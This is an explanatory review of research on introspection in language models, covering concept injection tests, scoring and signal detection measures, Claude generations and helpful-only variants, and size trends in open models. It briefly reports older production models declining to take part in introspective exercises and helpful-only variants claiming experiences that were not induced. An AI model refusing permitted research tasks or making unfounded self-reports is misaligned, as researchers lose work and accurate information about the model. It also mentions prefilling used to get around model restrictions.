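# How model scale, capability and post-training affect introspective ability in language models

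## What is compared when models are tested for introspection

A language model introspects when its internal state causes it to report that state accurately, without inferring the state from its own output. Models produce fluent statements about themselves whether or not anything inside them supports what they say, because their training text is full of people describing their own thoughts. Researchers therefore cannot tell from conversation alone whether a model introspects. They need cases in which they already know the internal state and can check the report against it. Some models do better than others in such tests, and researchers disagree about whether size, general capability or the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant accounts for the difference.

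A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, are what "internal state" means in most of the experiments. Anyone who runs the model can record or change them while it works.

### Four criteria

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets out four criteria for introspection that much of the recent work starts from. One is that a model's report about itself must be accurate. A model fails this if it claims knowledge it lacks or misdescribes how it does arithmetic. Another is that the report must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself "a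 transformer-based language model" is accurate, but its report is not grounded, because it learned the phrase in training and would repeat it whatever its internal state.

Internality requires that the state influence the report through processes inside the model, not through text the model has already written. Suppose a researcher pushes a model so hard toward one topic that the model keeps returning to it. After a few sentences, the model may report that it keeps returning to the topic, but it could have inferred this from its own text, as any reader could.

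The last criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The question naturally leads the model to begin "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The report is accurate and grounded, and the model did not infer it from earlier output. Yet the model did not represent its own state before producing the word. Lindsey requires an internal representation of having a thought about love, beyond the tendency to say "love".

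Lindsey concedes that the experiments do not demonstrate such representations directly. They test for them indirectly, through the choice of question. If the researcher asks whether the model notices an unexpected thought, an impulse to say "love" does not by itself produce the word "yes". However, Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, points out that a disturbance may make a model favour certain answers even if no part of the model has read the disturbed state, and holds that behavioural tests can limit this possibility but cannot exclude it.

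Some authors also use "introspection" for a model's ability to predict how it would answer a hypothetical question, which Lindsey prefers to call self-modelling. This ability and introspection in the narrower sense may rely on different mechanisms, so applying a result about one to the other requires further evidence.

### How concept injection works

The main test of grounding is concept injection. It begins with a concept vector, a pattern of activations that stands for a concept. Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, say "bread", and records the activations at the last token before the answer. The same recording for 100 other words yields an average, and subtraction gives the vector:

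v = (activations for "bread") − (average activations for the other words)

Subtraction cancels out whatever all such prompts have in common, so the remaining vector mostly represents bread, though it may carry other meanings for the model that no one intended. A vector can also come from a contrasting pair of prompts. Lindsey subtracted activations on a control prompt from activations on text in capital letters and injected the result into Claude Opus 4.1, which reported something like loudness or shouting.

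The researcher then adds the vector to the activations at one chosen layer:

h′ = h + α · v

Here h is the activations the model would have had without the injection, and α is the injection's strength. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers throughout each model. Models usually don't notice a weak injection. A very strong one overwhelms the model, which may say that fruits and vegetables are good for it, or produce garbled text. At intermediate strengths, with the injection about two thirds of the way through the model's layers, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials.

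Each model's headline score comes from its best combination of layer and strength, with 50 trials per combination. At a true rate of 20%, the standard error of a single estimate is nearly 6 percentage points, so choosing the highest of many estimates somewhat inflates every model's score. Small gaps between two models' best scores are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

In the prompt, the speaker introduces themselves as a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so on half of the trials. The speaker then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and lasts through the answer. On control trials, the researcher injects nothing and keeps everything else the same.

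A second language model grades the answers. Lindsey's grader, Claude Sonnet 4, counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, affirmed an injected thought, named the right concept or a close relative, and did not use the word before affirming the thought. The rule about order enforces internality. In one trial with "amphitheaters", the model denied any injection, used the word out of place, and then corrected itself. This counts as a failure because the model could have noticed the injection by reading its own slip. Another answer denied any injection but went on to mention the calm of the ocean while the "ocean" vector was active. It also counts as a failure, although the vector had plainly affected the output.

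Injection may make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no rise in affirmative answers. The control is useful but fairly easy to pass. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models and added questions closer in form to the original. At one setting, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials. It affirmed injected thoughts more often than that at the same setting, so there is still some effect, but a raw count of affirmative answers would overstate it.

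### Rates and net scores

The detection rate is the share of injection trials in which the model says it notices an injection. The false positive rate is the share of control trials in which it says the same. Identification means naming the injected concept correctly. It often fails where detection succeeds, so a score that requires the right name will be lower than one that counts detection alone. Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" about three times out of four. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) measures identification separately by writing the opening of the model's answer ("Yes, I detect an injected thought") and letting the model supply only the concept.

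Studies also differ in which trials they count. Lindsey treats an incoherent answer as a failure, whereas Lederman and Mahowald drop incoherent answers before computing detection rates. If a model produces gibberish on half of its injection trials and reports an injection on half of the rest, its detection rate is 25% when the incoherent answers are counted and 50% when they are dropped.

A detection rate can only be interpreted alongside the false positive rate. Suppose model A answers yes on 40 of 100 injection trials and 40 of 100 control trials. Only half of its 80 yes answers are right, so a researcher learns nothing from a yes. Model B answers yes on only 16 of 100 injection trials and 2 of 100 control trials. It misses most injections, but 16 of its 18 yes answers are right. Model A has a much higher detection rate, but only model B distinguishes the two kinds of trial. *Mechanisms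 of Introspective Awareness* reports results like model A's for the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, which, before any training as an assistant, answered yes on about 40% of injection trials and 42% of control trials.

A net score corrects for this by subtracting the false positive rate from a success rate, but papers differ in what they count as success. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* subtracts false positives from detections when it compares training methods. Lindsey subtracts them from correct identifications, which makes the standard stricter for successes than for false positives, because a false positive requires only a yes answer. A model with 50% detection, 20% correct identification and 30% false positives would score +20 points by the first method and −10 by the second. A model can therefore score below zero by Lindsey's method even if it has a real ability to detect.

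### Sensitivity and threshold

Even a well-defined net score mixes two properties of a model. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, separates them. It assumes that each trial produces some amount of internal evidence for an injection, and that the observer says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is how far apart the evidence on injection trials and on control trials lies. The threshold is how much evidence the observer needs before saying yes. The standard measure of sensitivity is

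d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false positive rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1, and 16% becomes about −1. The scale stretches toward the ends, so the step from 2% to 16% is as large as the one from 30% to 70%. The companion measure for the threshold is c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false positive rate)], and a positive c means the model is reluctant to say yes. The following comparison adds a third invented model, C.

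| Invented model | Detection rate | False positive rate | Net score (detection only) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 0 points | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 16% | 2% | 14 points | 1.06 | 1.52 |
| C | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 1.05 | 0 |

Models B and C distinguish injection from no injection about equally well, but C's net score is almost three times B's because B says yes far less readily. If B were an older release and C a newer one, someone comparing their net scores would conclude that introspection had improved, when the newer model was only readier to say yes.

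The d′ formula gives no finite value for the best-known results. Claude production models, the versions with the post-training used for public release, gave no false positives in 100 control trials, and z of 0% is minus infinity. Researchers usually correct for this by adding half a response to each count and one trial to each total, but the result then depends on how many control trials they ran. With 20 detections in 100 injection trials, d′ is about 1.7 if there are no false positives in 100 control trials, and about 2.5 if there are none in 1,000.

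A false positive rate of zero is good evidence that a model's affirmative answers mean something. But if every model in a comparison has a rate of zero, d′ and c both vary with the detection rate alone. Neither can then show whether a model with more detections is more sensitive or only less cautious, so the models can't reliably be ranked by sensitivity. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the reverse situation in a different task, where hit rates were near 100% and d′ therefore reflected only how rarely a model raised a false alarm.

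### What "a better model" can mean

Models compared in introspection tests can differ in size, general capability and post-training. Size is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. General capability is how well a model does across many unrelated tasks, which depends on its data and training as well as its size. Post-training is all training after the initial phase of learning to predict text. Released models commonly differ in several of these respects at once, which Lindsey names as a limitation of comparing Claude models. The release order of Claude models is also an imperfect guide to their capability, since Claude Opus 3 outperforms some later models in some areas.

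These causes can act on different quantities, as a study of tool use shows. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether using a given tool was wise in a given situation. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family of models, but the threshold for saying yes had no common relation to size across families. Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had opposite biases, one towards no and the other towards yes. A change in yes-or-no answers between two releases therefore need not reflect a change in what the models can tell apart. The study is not evidence that introspective sensitivity grows with size, because the task did not involve introspection.

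Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then happens in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference training, which comes next and often uses direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and training reinforces those that earn a high score. OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, went through the stages in this order, and its developers released a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each. Comparing these checkpoints shows at which stage a behaviour appears while holding model size constant.

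Helpful-only models can also be compared with production models. Anthropic builds both from the same base model but post-trains the helpful-only model to avoid refusals, with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. The base model therefore cannot explain a difference between the two, but any of several differences in post-training could. A model that is less inclined to refuse may also say yes on less evidence.

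### Having an ability and showing it

A model may have a low detection rate because it has no route from its internal state to its report, or because a habit from post-training blocks that route. Lederman and Mahowald found signs of a blocked route. On trials where their models denied an injection that had taken place, they translated the activations of the middle layers into probabilities for the next word. The ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on control trials, but late layers then suppressed it. Injection lowered the ratio on ordinary questions whose answer is no, which is evidence against a general push toward "yes".

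Internal traces are only limited evidence of introspection, however. Ferrara tested eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters and found that none could report better than chance whether their computation had been altered. In two of them, a simple classifier trained on the activations could detect the alteration, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%. Some trace was to be expected, because the researcher had introduced the alteration. The classifier shows that the information was available, but not that the model had any means of using it.

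Post-training can weaken or strengthen the link between what a model represents and what it answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open base models with their post-trained versions on judgments about text. On average, post-training made answers less sensitive to whether a person or an AI had written a German text. But it repaired the answers of several base models about whether negated statements were true, which their activations already encoded almost perfectly.

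Elicitation means using a prompt or light training to bring out an ability that a model already has, rather than teaching it a new one. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. Ferrara fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 800 examples, half of them with an alteration present, and it then classified all 200 test trials correctly, including 100 alterations absent from its training. The small number of examples might suggest that the model already had the ability, but they also rewarded exactly the report being tested, as teaching would. A change that doesn't mention injected thoughts is more informative. For instance, if weakening a model's habit of refusal raises detection much more than false positives, the gain is difficult to explain unless the model already had some mechanism linking its internal state to its reports.

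## Claude generations and their helpful-only variants

Giving successive models from one developer the same tests can show whether better models introspect better. In October 2025 Lindsey did this with nine production Claude models, listed here from oldest to newest: Haiku 3, Sonnet 3, Opus 3, Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.5 (the later of its two versions), Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The numbers mark generations, and within a generation Haiku is the smallest model and Opus the largest. The paper gives no parameter counts, so the names are the only guide to size. Lindsey also tested helpful-only variants of these models, which Anthropic has not released, and ran the injection test on some base models.

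### Noticing an injected thought

The injection test used 50 concepts, mostly ordinary words such as "dust", "trumpets", "secrecy" and "milk", with a separate set of vectors for each model. Claude Sonnet 4, the grader, was also one of the nine models tested.

At its best setting, Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1, succeeding about 20% of the time. Some of the other models succeeded at lower rates. Lindsey gives a number only for the top two and plots the rest, adding that performance among the others "does not strongly correlate with model capability".

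The production models gave no false positives in 100 control trials, but their true false positive rate could still be above zero. A model with a 3% rate would give none in 100 trials about 5% of the time. This matters little for a model that succeeds in 20% of trials, but if a model succeeds in only 4%, a "yes" alone would be weak evidence, and its few successes are credible only because it also names the concept correctly.

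An observer who believed the prompt's claim that half of the trials contain an injection, and who considered misses as bad as false alarms, would say yes whenever an injection seemed more likely than not. With weak evidence, such an observer would often miss injections and often raise false alarms. The Claude models missed most injections but raised no false alarms, which suggests that they have a very strict threshold for saying yes. This threshold probably caused some of their misses.

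Lindsey also injected concepts while asking only "What are you thinking about?" or "What's going on in your mind?". On these questions, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did much better than the other models, so Sonnet 4's ranking depends on which question the researcher asks. But a model can pass this version simply because the vector makes it more likely to say the word, as in the earlier example of "love". Sonnet 4 may be easier to influence in this way than older models without being any better at recognising the influence.

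### Telling a thought from a text

The concept vectors come from activations that written words produce, so an injection might make a model hallucinate text. To check this, Lindsey showed each model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and injected an unrelated concept over the sentence's tokens. Lindsey used one prompt to ask which word the model thought about when reading the line, and another to ask it to repeat the line. A model succeeded only if it answered both correctly.

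The repeated sentence had to match the original word for word. For the other answer, the grader looked at ten words, including the injected concept, and chose the one most closely related to what the model had said. Guessing would therefore succeed 10% of the time on this half of the task. Across 50 pairs of sentences and concepts, every model did well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. As in the first experiment, Opus 4.1 performed best when the concept was injected about two thirds of the way through its layers.

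The result makes it unlikely that the injection merely overwrites what a model reads, but it is weaker evidence of introspection than the first experiment. The vector supplies the word the model is asked for, so the model can answer correctly without detecting anything unusual. This may be why all nine models passed a test of this kind even though most of them rarely noticed an injection. Lindsey considers the result unsurprising because earlier research had found abstract representations in the middle and late layers, but finds it interesting that the model can draw on either the sentence or the injected concept, depending on the request.

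The ranking may also partly reflect how well models follow terse instructions. Lindsey limited replies to the question about thoughts to five tokens, so a model that opened with a polite preamble could reach the limit before answering. Removing the words "Answer immediately" from the prompt lowered the Opus models' scores substantially. Lindsey also excluded the helpful-only variants of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 because they did not follow the required format. Format-following tends to improve with capability and training, and it can raise a model's score even if the model has no better access to its own states.

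### Disowning prefilled words

Users can prefill a model's reply, which means writing its opening for the model. Lindsey asked each model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, models usually answered that it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the exchange with the vector for "bread" active while the model read the sentence, before the prefilled reply. Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often, and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. The visible text was the same in both cases, so something in the model's earlier activations must have affected whether it accepted the word. Injecting the same vector after the prefilled word, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect.

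Each model's score was the largest fall in its rate of disowning prefilled words, measured against trials with no injection or trials with an unrelated concept, whichever had the lower rate. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest falls, and many of the other models showed smaller ones. The fall cannot exceed the starting rate, so a model that disowns 40% of prefilled words can score at most 40 percentage points, compared with 90 for a model that disowns 90%, however much it relies on its earlier activations.

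The starting rate depends partly on post-training. People use prefilling to get around a model's restrictions, and Anthropic trains its models to resist this. A newer model may therefore score higher because it has had more practice at spotting words that someone else put into its reply. Lindsey suggests that checking a reply against earlier activations could be useful for this purpose. In that case the ability would still be introspective, but the improvement would come from a particular kind of training and not from general intelligence.

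In Opus 4.1, this effect was strongest when the injection was slightly past the middle of the model. The layer that worked best in the other two experiments did not work here. Lindsey infers that different mechanisms are involved. If so, something that improves one won't necessarily improve the other.

### Keeping a word in mind

In the last experiment, which tested control, Lindsey told each model to write out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations during the writing and the vector for that word. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

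In all nine models, the word's pattern rose above the level of unrelated words when the model was told to think about the word. It was also stronger than when the model was told not to think about it. The difference between the two instructions was typically larger in the earlier and less capable models. If the size of that difference measures control, control tended to decrease as capability increased.

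The models also differed in the final layer, where the pattern could most directly affect the next word. It was still present there in all the Claude 3 models but had faded to the baseline in Opus 4.1. One interpretation is that Opus 4.1 can represent a thought without expressing it. Lindsey also suggests a simpler explanation: a more capable model is more confident about the next word, and the representation of that word obscures the others. The task doesn't require the model to report an internal state, and Lindsey notes that success may not require introspection. The task therefore has little bearing on whether capable models introspect better.

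### Production models and their helpful-only variants

On the injection test, some of the helpful-only variants, which share their base models with the production versions, claimed to notice injections in many control trials, where Lindsey had injected nothing. Production Opus 4 made no such claims. The helpful-only Opus 4 most often claimed to find "apple" or "elephant", and sometimes an umbrella, a carousel or the colour blue.

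The helpful-only variants of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 did better. Their success rates were significantly higher than their false positive rates, even though a success required the right concept and a false positive required only a "yes". This means that the injection itself made "yes" more frequent. A model that answered "yes" on 30% of all trials, with or without an injection, could name the concept correctly on at most 30% of injection trials. It could do so without having noticed anything, because the vector is still active after the "yes" and will often push the model towards the right word.

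An injection might still make these variants say yes to any question. Lindsey reports the control with unrelated questions only for the production version of Opus 4.1, and a variant that Anthropic trained to avoid refusals could be more suggestible.

If the ability is real in these variants, the production models' scores may understate it. Lindsey observes that some older production models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and the grading counts this reluctance as failure. Under the grader's instructions, for example, a model fails if it replies that it has no thoughts or mental states and so cannot detect an injected one. On a control trial, the same reply is not a false positive, because it claims no injection. A model that always replied this way would therefore have a detection rate and a false positive rate of zero, the same as a model that tried to detect an injection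 on every trial and never found one.

If a model is reluctant to try on some trials, its score falls proportionally. A model that could notice and name 20% of injections when it tried, but declined to try on 70% of trials, would score 6%. The score alone would not distinguish it from a model that always tried and succeeded 6% of the time.

A model may also cooperate but report an injection only when the evidence is strong. If both had a d′ of 1.5, a production model with a 0.1% false positive rate on control trials would detect about 6% of injections, while a helpful-only variant with a 10% rate would detect about 59%.

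Some variants do not fit this account because post-training against refusal gave them many false positives without a comparable gain in successes. In those cases it led to unfounded claims and did not provide evidence of a hidden ability. Helpful-only training also puts less emphasis on honesty, which might by itself make a model more likely to claim an experience the prompt suggests. The comparison therefore shows that post-training strongly affects the score, but it does not isolate the effect of refusal.

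### Does capability explain the lead of Opus 4 and 4.1?

Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, and Lindsey takes this to suggest that overall improvements in intelligence aid introspection. The same two models came first in three experiments that use different tasks and do not all depend on the same layer, so a quirk of one prompt is unlikely to explain their lead.

But Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 are not fully independent cases. Opus 4.1 is an update of Opus 4, so whatever is unusual about the older model, including its post-training, could have carried over. Lindsey reports only a weak relation to capability among the other seven models. If capability were the main cause, we would expect some gradual rise from Haiku 3 to Sonnet 4, unless introspective ability appears only above a certain level of capability.

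Size alone does not explain the lead either, because the production version of Opus 3, also the largest model of its generation, does not stand out on the injection test. Its helpful-only variant can tell injection trials from controls, so reluctance may have lowered the production version's score. This complicates comparisons between generations, because newer models are more capable but may also be more willing to take the question seriously, and either change would raise their scores. None of the base models had a net score above zero, so pretraining alone was not enough. Lindsey concedes in a footnote that the gaps between post-trained models could come from pretraining, post-training or both.

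Scoring each model at its best setting also inflates the scores, and at low success rates the inflation can be large. Take a model that succeeds 4% of the time at every setting, and suppose that there are 40 settings, for example four strengths at ten layers. (Lindsey does not state the number of layers, so 40 is an assumption.) With 50 trials per setting, the model averages two successes. Let F(k) be the probability of at most k successes at one setting. If the settings are independent, the expected number of successes at the best one is

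E[best] = Σ (1 − F(k)⁴⁰), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

For instance, F(4) is about 0.951, and 0.951⁴⁰ is about 0.13, so at least one setting will reach five successes (a score of 10%) about 87% of the time. The whole sum comes to about 5.5 successes, so the model's expected best score is about 11%, nearly three times its true rate. In practice, the true rate will vary across settings, because weak injections go unnoticed and strong ones produce gibberish. With only ten effective settings, the expected best score would still be about 9%.

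Selection of this kind cannot explain the result for Opus 4 and 4.1. In the example, the chance that any of the 40 settings reaches ten successes (20%) is roughly one in 1,000. Opus 4.1 also detected 18% of injections in 50 trials with a slightly altered prompt. But selection can easily change the order of the weaker models. In the example, the best scores of two identical models would differ by at least 4 percentage points about a quarter of the time.

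The same noise could also hide a modest but real trend among the other seven models. At a single setting with 50 trials, a model with a true rate of 6% would score no higher than one with a true rate of 2% in more than a fifth of comparisons. The weak relation between capability and performance in these seven models is therefore not strong evidence that capability is irrelevant.

A researcher could avoid the inflation by choosing the best setting on one set of trials and scoring the model on new ones. Differences in post-training are harder to remove. Lindsey proposes giving every model the same light training in introspective tasks, which might remove gaps caused by quirks of post-training and leave those that reflect ability. Researchers would need to check that the training had not simply taught each model the task.

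### Claude models released since

Anthropic has since released several more generations, reaching Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 by September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), these are two configurations of one model with different safeguards. No newer scores comparing Claude models on Lindsey's injection test are known, though Anthropic's 2026 system cards may contain some. It is therefore unclear whether the lead of Opus 4 and 4.1 was the start of a trend.

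Newer evidence on the control of internal states comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, which turns the activations at a given layer into a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to say, immediately or later. They built it by measuring how small changes in the activations affect the model's output and averaging the effects over 1,000 texts.

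They used the lens while a model copied a sentence and carried out an unrelated mental task. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a line about an old painting, "orange" topped the lens's list at a range of layers. When it was told to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones. The target almost never appeared without such an instruction. When models were told to think about the target, it appeared in a substantial share of trials, and this share tended to rise with model size. When they were told to ignore it, the share was much lower but not zero.

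This result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that instructions had a larger effect on less capable models, but the two studies measured different things. Lindsey compared the average strength of a word's pattern under two opposite instructions, whereas Gurnee and colleagues counted how often the target reached the top of the list anywhere in the text, at any layer. A word can reach the top at a single point even if its average strength is modest. Gurnee and colleagues' comparison also comes closer to isolating the effect of size because it stays within one generation, although models of one generation may still differ in data and post-training.

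The lens may work less well on smaller models. In a separate experiment on two-step factual questions, the researchers used it to replace an unspoken intermediate idea with another, for example "spider" with "ant" in a question about legs. The answer changed to match in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Either Haiku relies less on intermediate ideas, or the lens finds them less accurately. If the lens is less accurate on Haiku, that would explain some of the rise with model size in the control experiment.

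The same researchers tested a production model and its base model on 40 concepts, telling each model not to think about the concept while it copied a sentence. Both models copied the sentence perfectly, but the forbidden concept still appeared in their activations in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared near the top of the list of words read from the activations in 93% of the production model's trials, and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% for the base model. Neither "damn" nor the "fail" words appeared in either model when the instruction was to think about the concept.

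Post-training may thus have added something like a negative evaluation of the model's own failure. Gurnee and colleagues offer this reading tentatively because they have not shown that the failure causes the words to appear. The instruction to suppress a thought might be enough to produce them. The model also did not report anything, so the result concerns a possible precursor of introspection rather than introspection itself.

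Their version of the injection test cannot extend Lindsey's scores, because they prefilled the model's reply with a claim to have detected an injected thought. This spared the model from deciding whether it had detected one, which was the hard part for Opus 4 and 4.1. The model only had to name the concept, and it did so correctly in most trials. Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant", one of the two words that the helpful-only Opus 4 had most often claimed to find when nothing had been injected.

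## Small and large models within open families

Comparisons between Claude models could not isolate the effect of size. Developers of open models often release one design in several sizes, which anyone can compare on the same test. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) did this with Meta's Llama at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (1B, 3B and 8B) and Google's Gemma-4 at about 2B, 4B and 26B. They found that injection made Llama 8B more likely to answer "yes" to any question, so they did not rely on Lindsey's yes-or-no question.

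### A push towards yes on any question

Before choosing a word, a model gives every candidate a score called a logit. The gap between two logits sets the odds between the two words:

P(yes) / P(no) = e^(logit of "yes" − logit of "no")

A gap of −10 gives "yes" a probability of about 0.005%. If an injection raises the gap to −6, the probability is still only 0.25%, so the model will almost always answer "no" even though the injection has moved it a long way towards "yes".

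Hahami and colleagues measured this gap on Llama 8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength. They asked whether the model had detected an injected thought and, under the same injection, asked control questions like Lindsey's, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across the 40 combinations, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999. They were also equal in size, which a high correlation does not guarantee, with an average difference of 0.006 logits. An appendix to the paper concludes from these figures that the model's yes answers reflect real sensitivity, while the main text concludes the opposite. The main text's reading is better, because the injection shifted the answers to absurd questions as much as the answers to the real one, which leaves no effect for introspection to explain.

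Godet, in *Introspection or confusion?* (2025), had already found the same pattern in a Mistral model with 22B parameters and in smaller Qwen and Llama models. As a control, Godet asked the models whether they believed that 1+1=3. As the injection grew stronger, "yes" gained on "no" by a similar amount for this question and the introspection question. Godet attributes this to the gap between the two words being close to zero on average, so that when a model is sure of "no", almost any disturbance pushes the gap up towards zero. At one intermediate strength, the Mistral model answered yes to the introspection question and no to the arithmetic question, which a researcher looking only at the answers would have counted as introspection.

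Hahami and colleagues suggest that the bias may not arise in sufficiently capable models, since Claude gave no extra yes answers to Lindsey's control questions. But Lindsey counted answers, and the logits can shift a lot without changing any answer.

*Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, a blog post by vgel, reports a more positive result for the 32B version of Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model for programming. The injection was active only while the model read the opening message and a preset reply, and it ended before the question. Godet's vector, by contrast, was active at the token just before the answer. Injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.15% to 0.52%, a change too small to notice in the model's ordinary answers. When the prompt also explained how a model could have access to its earlier states, the probability rose from 0.76% to 53%. On control questions with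 the same long prompt, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.001% to 0.005%.

Small probabilities can hide large shifts, so these figures are better compared in logits. Without the explanation, "cat" moved the gap by about 1.25 logits, compared with about 1.6 on the control questions (the published percentages are too coarse for a precise figure). The small signal could therefore be the same general push towards yes that Godet saw. With the explanation, "cat" moved the gap by 5.0 logits, about three times the shift on the controls, and "bread" moved it by 3.5, compared with about 1.1 on the controls. A general push towards yes does not explain differences that large.

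*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) extended this test to nine concepts. With the explanation in the prompt, the average probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% without an injection to 39.9% with one, while random noise of the same magnitude had almost no effect. However, the injection also shifted answers to questions that the model found confusing, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points, so it caused some general disturbance.

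Godet and vgel used different model families and prompts, and they injected at different points in the conversation, so their tests don't establish that introspection begins between 22B and 32B.

### Locating an injection and comparing two

Hahami and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with two tasks. In sentence localization, which they adopted from Godet, the model reads a list of numbered sentences while the researcher injects a concept vector over the words of one of them. The researcher tells the model in the prompt that one sentence has an injected thought and asks which. The number with the highest logit counts as the answer. The researcher repeats the trial with the same list until every sentence has received the injection once.

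In the strength comparison task, the researcher injects the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, such as 7 and 3, and asks the model which sentence has the stronger injection. The researcher then swaps the strengths and asks again.

A bias towards yes cannot affect either task, because "yes" is not among the possible answers. If the injection raises the logits z of all the sentence numbers by the same amount b, the highest one stays the highest:

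argmax (z₁ + b, …, z_N + b) = argmax (z₁, …, z_N)

Favouring a particular number does not raise a model's accuracy above chance either. A model that always answers "1" is right once in every N trials of the localization task, and half the time in the comparison. Injecting a concept can push a model towards the right answer when the task is to name that concept, but there is no reason to expect a vector for "bread" to make the answer "4" more likely.

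Both tasks also keep a model's readiness to say yes from affecting the results, which makes them useful for comparing models that differ in caution. But this works because the model is told that an injection has taken place, so neither task tests whether it would have noticed one.

Localization may also require less than it seems to. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected random vectors into networks with OLMo 3 32B's architecture but random, untrained weights. A simple classifier used the activations just after a list of nine sentences to identify the altered sentence, and was right 31.5% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The architecture alone therefore carries a trace of the injection forward to later words. A trained model that gives the right sentence number has turned such a trace into a report, but it may have no wider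 ability to inspect its own computation.

### How the choice of score changes the size trend

The Llama results before any training on the task look very different depending on how one summarises them.

| Llama model | Best setting, 5 sentences | Best setting, 10 sentences | Average of all settings, 10 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | at or below 20% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| 3B | about 65% | 100% | 14.4% |
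| 8B | about 88% | 100% | 16.8% |
| Chance | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Hahami and colleagues injected at every third layer in both versions. They used strengths from 1 to 250 with five sentences, but only from 1 to 10 with ten sentences. Oddly, the 3B model reached 100% on the longer list but only 65% on the shorter one, which they do not explain. The two evaluations used different sets of concepts, 1,000 in one and 50 in the other, and perhaps somewhat different prompts, so comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons between columns.

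The best scores on five sentences suggest that the ability appears somewhere between 1B and 3B. Luck inflates these scores far less than it inflated Lindsey's, because each setting had 20 trials for every concept and position, or 100,000 in all. The 3B model can locate injections at its best setting, but a best score doesn't show how many other settings work.

The two columns for ten sentences come from the same evaluation but show very different effects of model size. In the best setting, the ability is nearly absent at 1B and complete at 3B, so the 8B model has no room to improve. On average, the 3B model scores 5 points higher than the 1B model, and the 8B model scores another 2 points higher.

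To see how both can be true, suppose that a model is always right at a share s of the settings and guesses at the rest. Its average is then

average = s + (1 − s) × 10%

The 3B model's average of 14.4% corresponds to a share of working settings s = 4.9%, and the 8B model's 16.8% to s = 7.6%. With about 40 settings, the 3B model would succeed at two and the 8B model at three. The best score jumps to 100% as soon as one setting works and cannot rise after that. If the range of working settings widens steadily with model size, a researcher who reports only the best score will see the ability appear suddenly and then plateau.

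Averages also depend on which settings the researcher includes. Adding strengths too low for any model to detect would pull every average towards 10% and make the differences between model sizes look smaller. A graph of accuracy at each layer and strength would be more informative than either summary.

The averages also don't show that growth is gradual. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 100, the best scores on five sentences are roughly 0, 56 and 85 for the 1B, 3B and 8B models, and the averages on ten sentences are 0, 5 and 8. In both series the step from 1B to 3B is about twice the step from 3B to 8B, though both steps are much smaller in the averages. Three models are too few to distinguish a threshold from steady growth.

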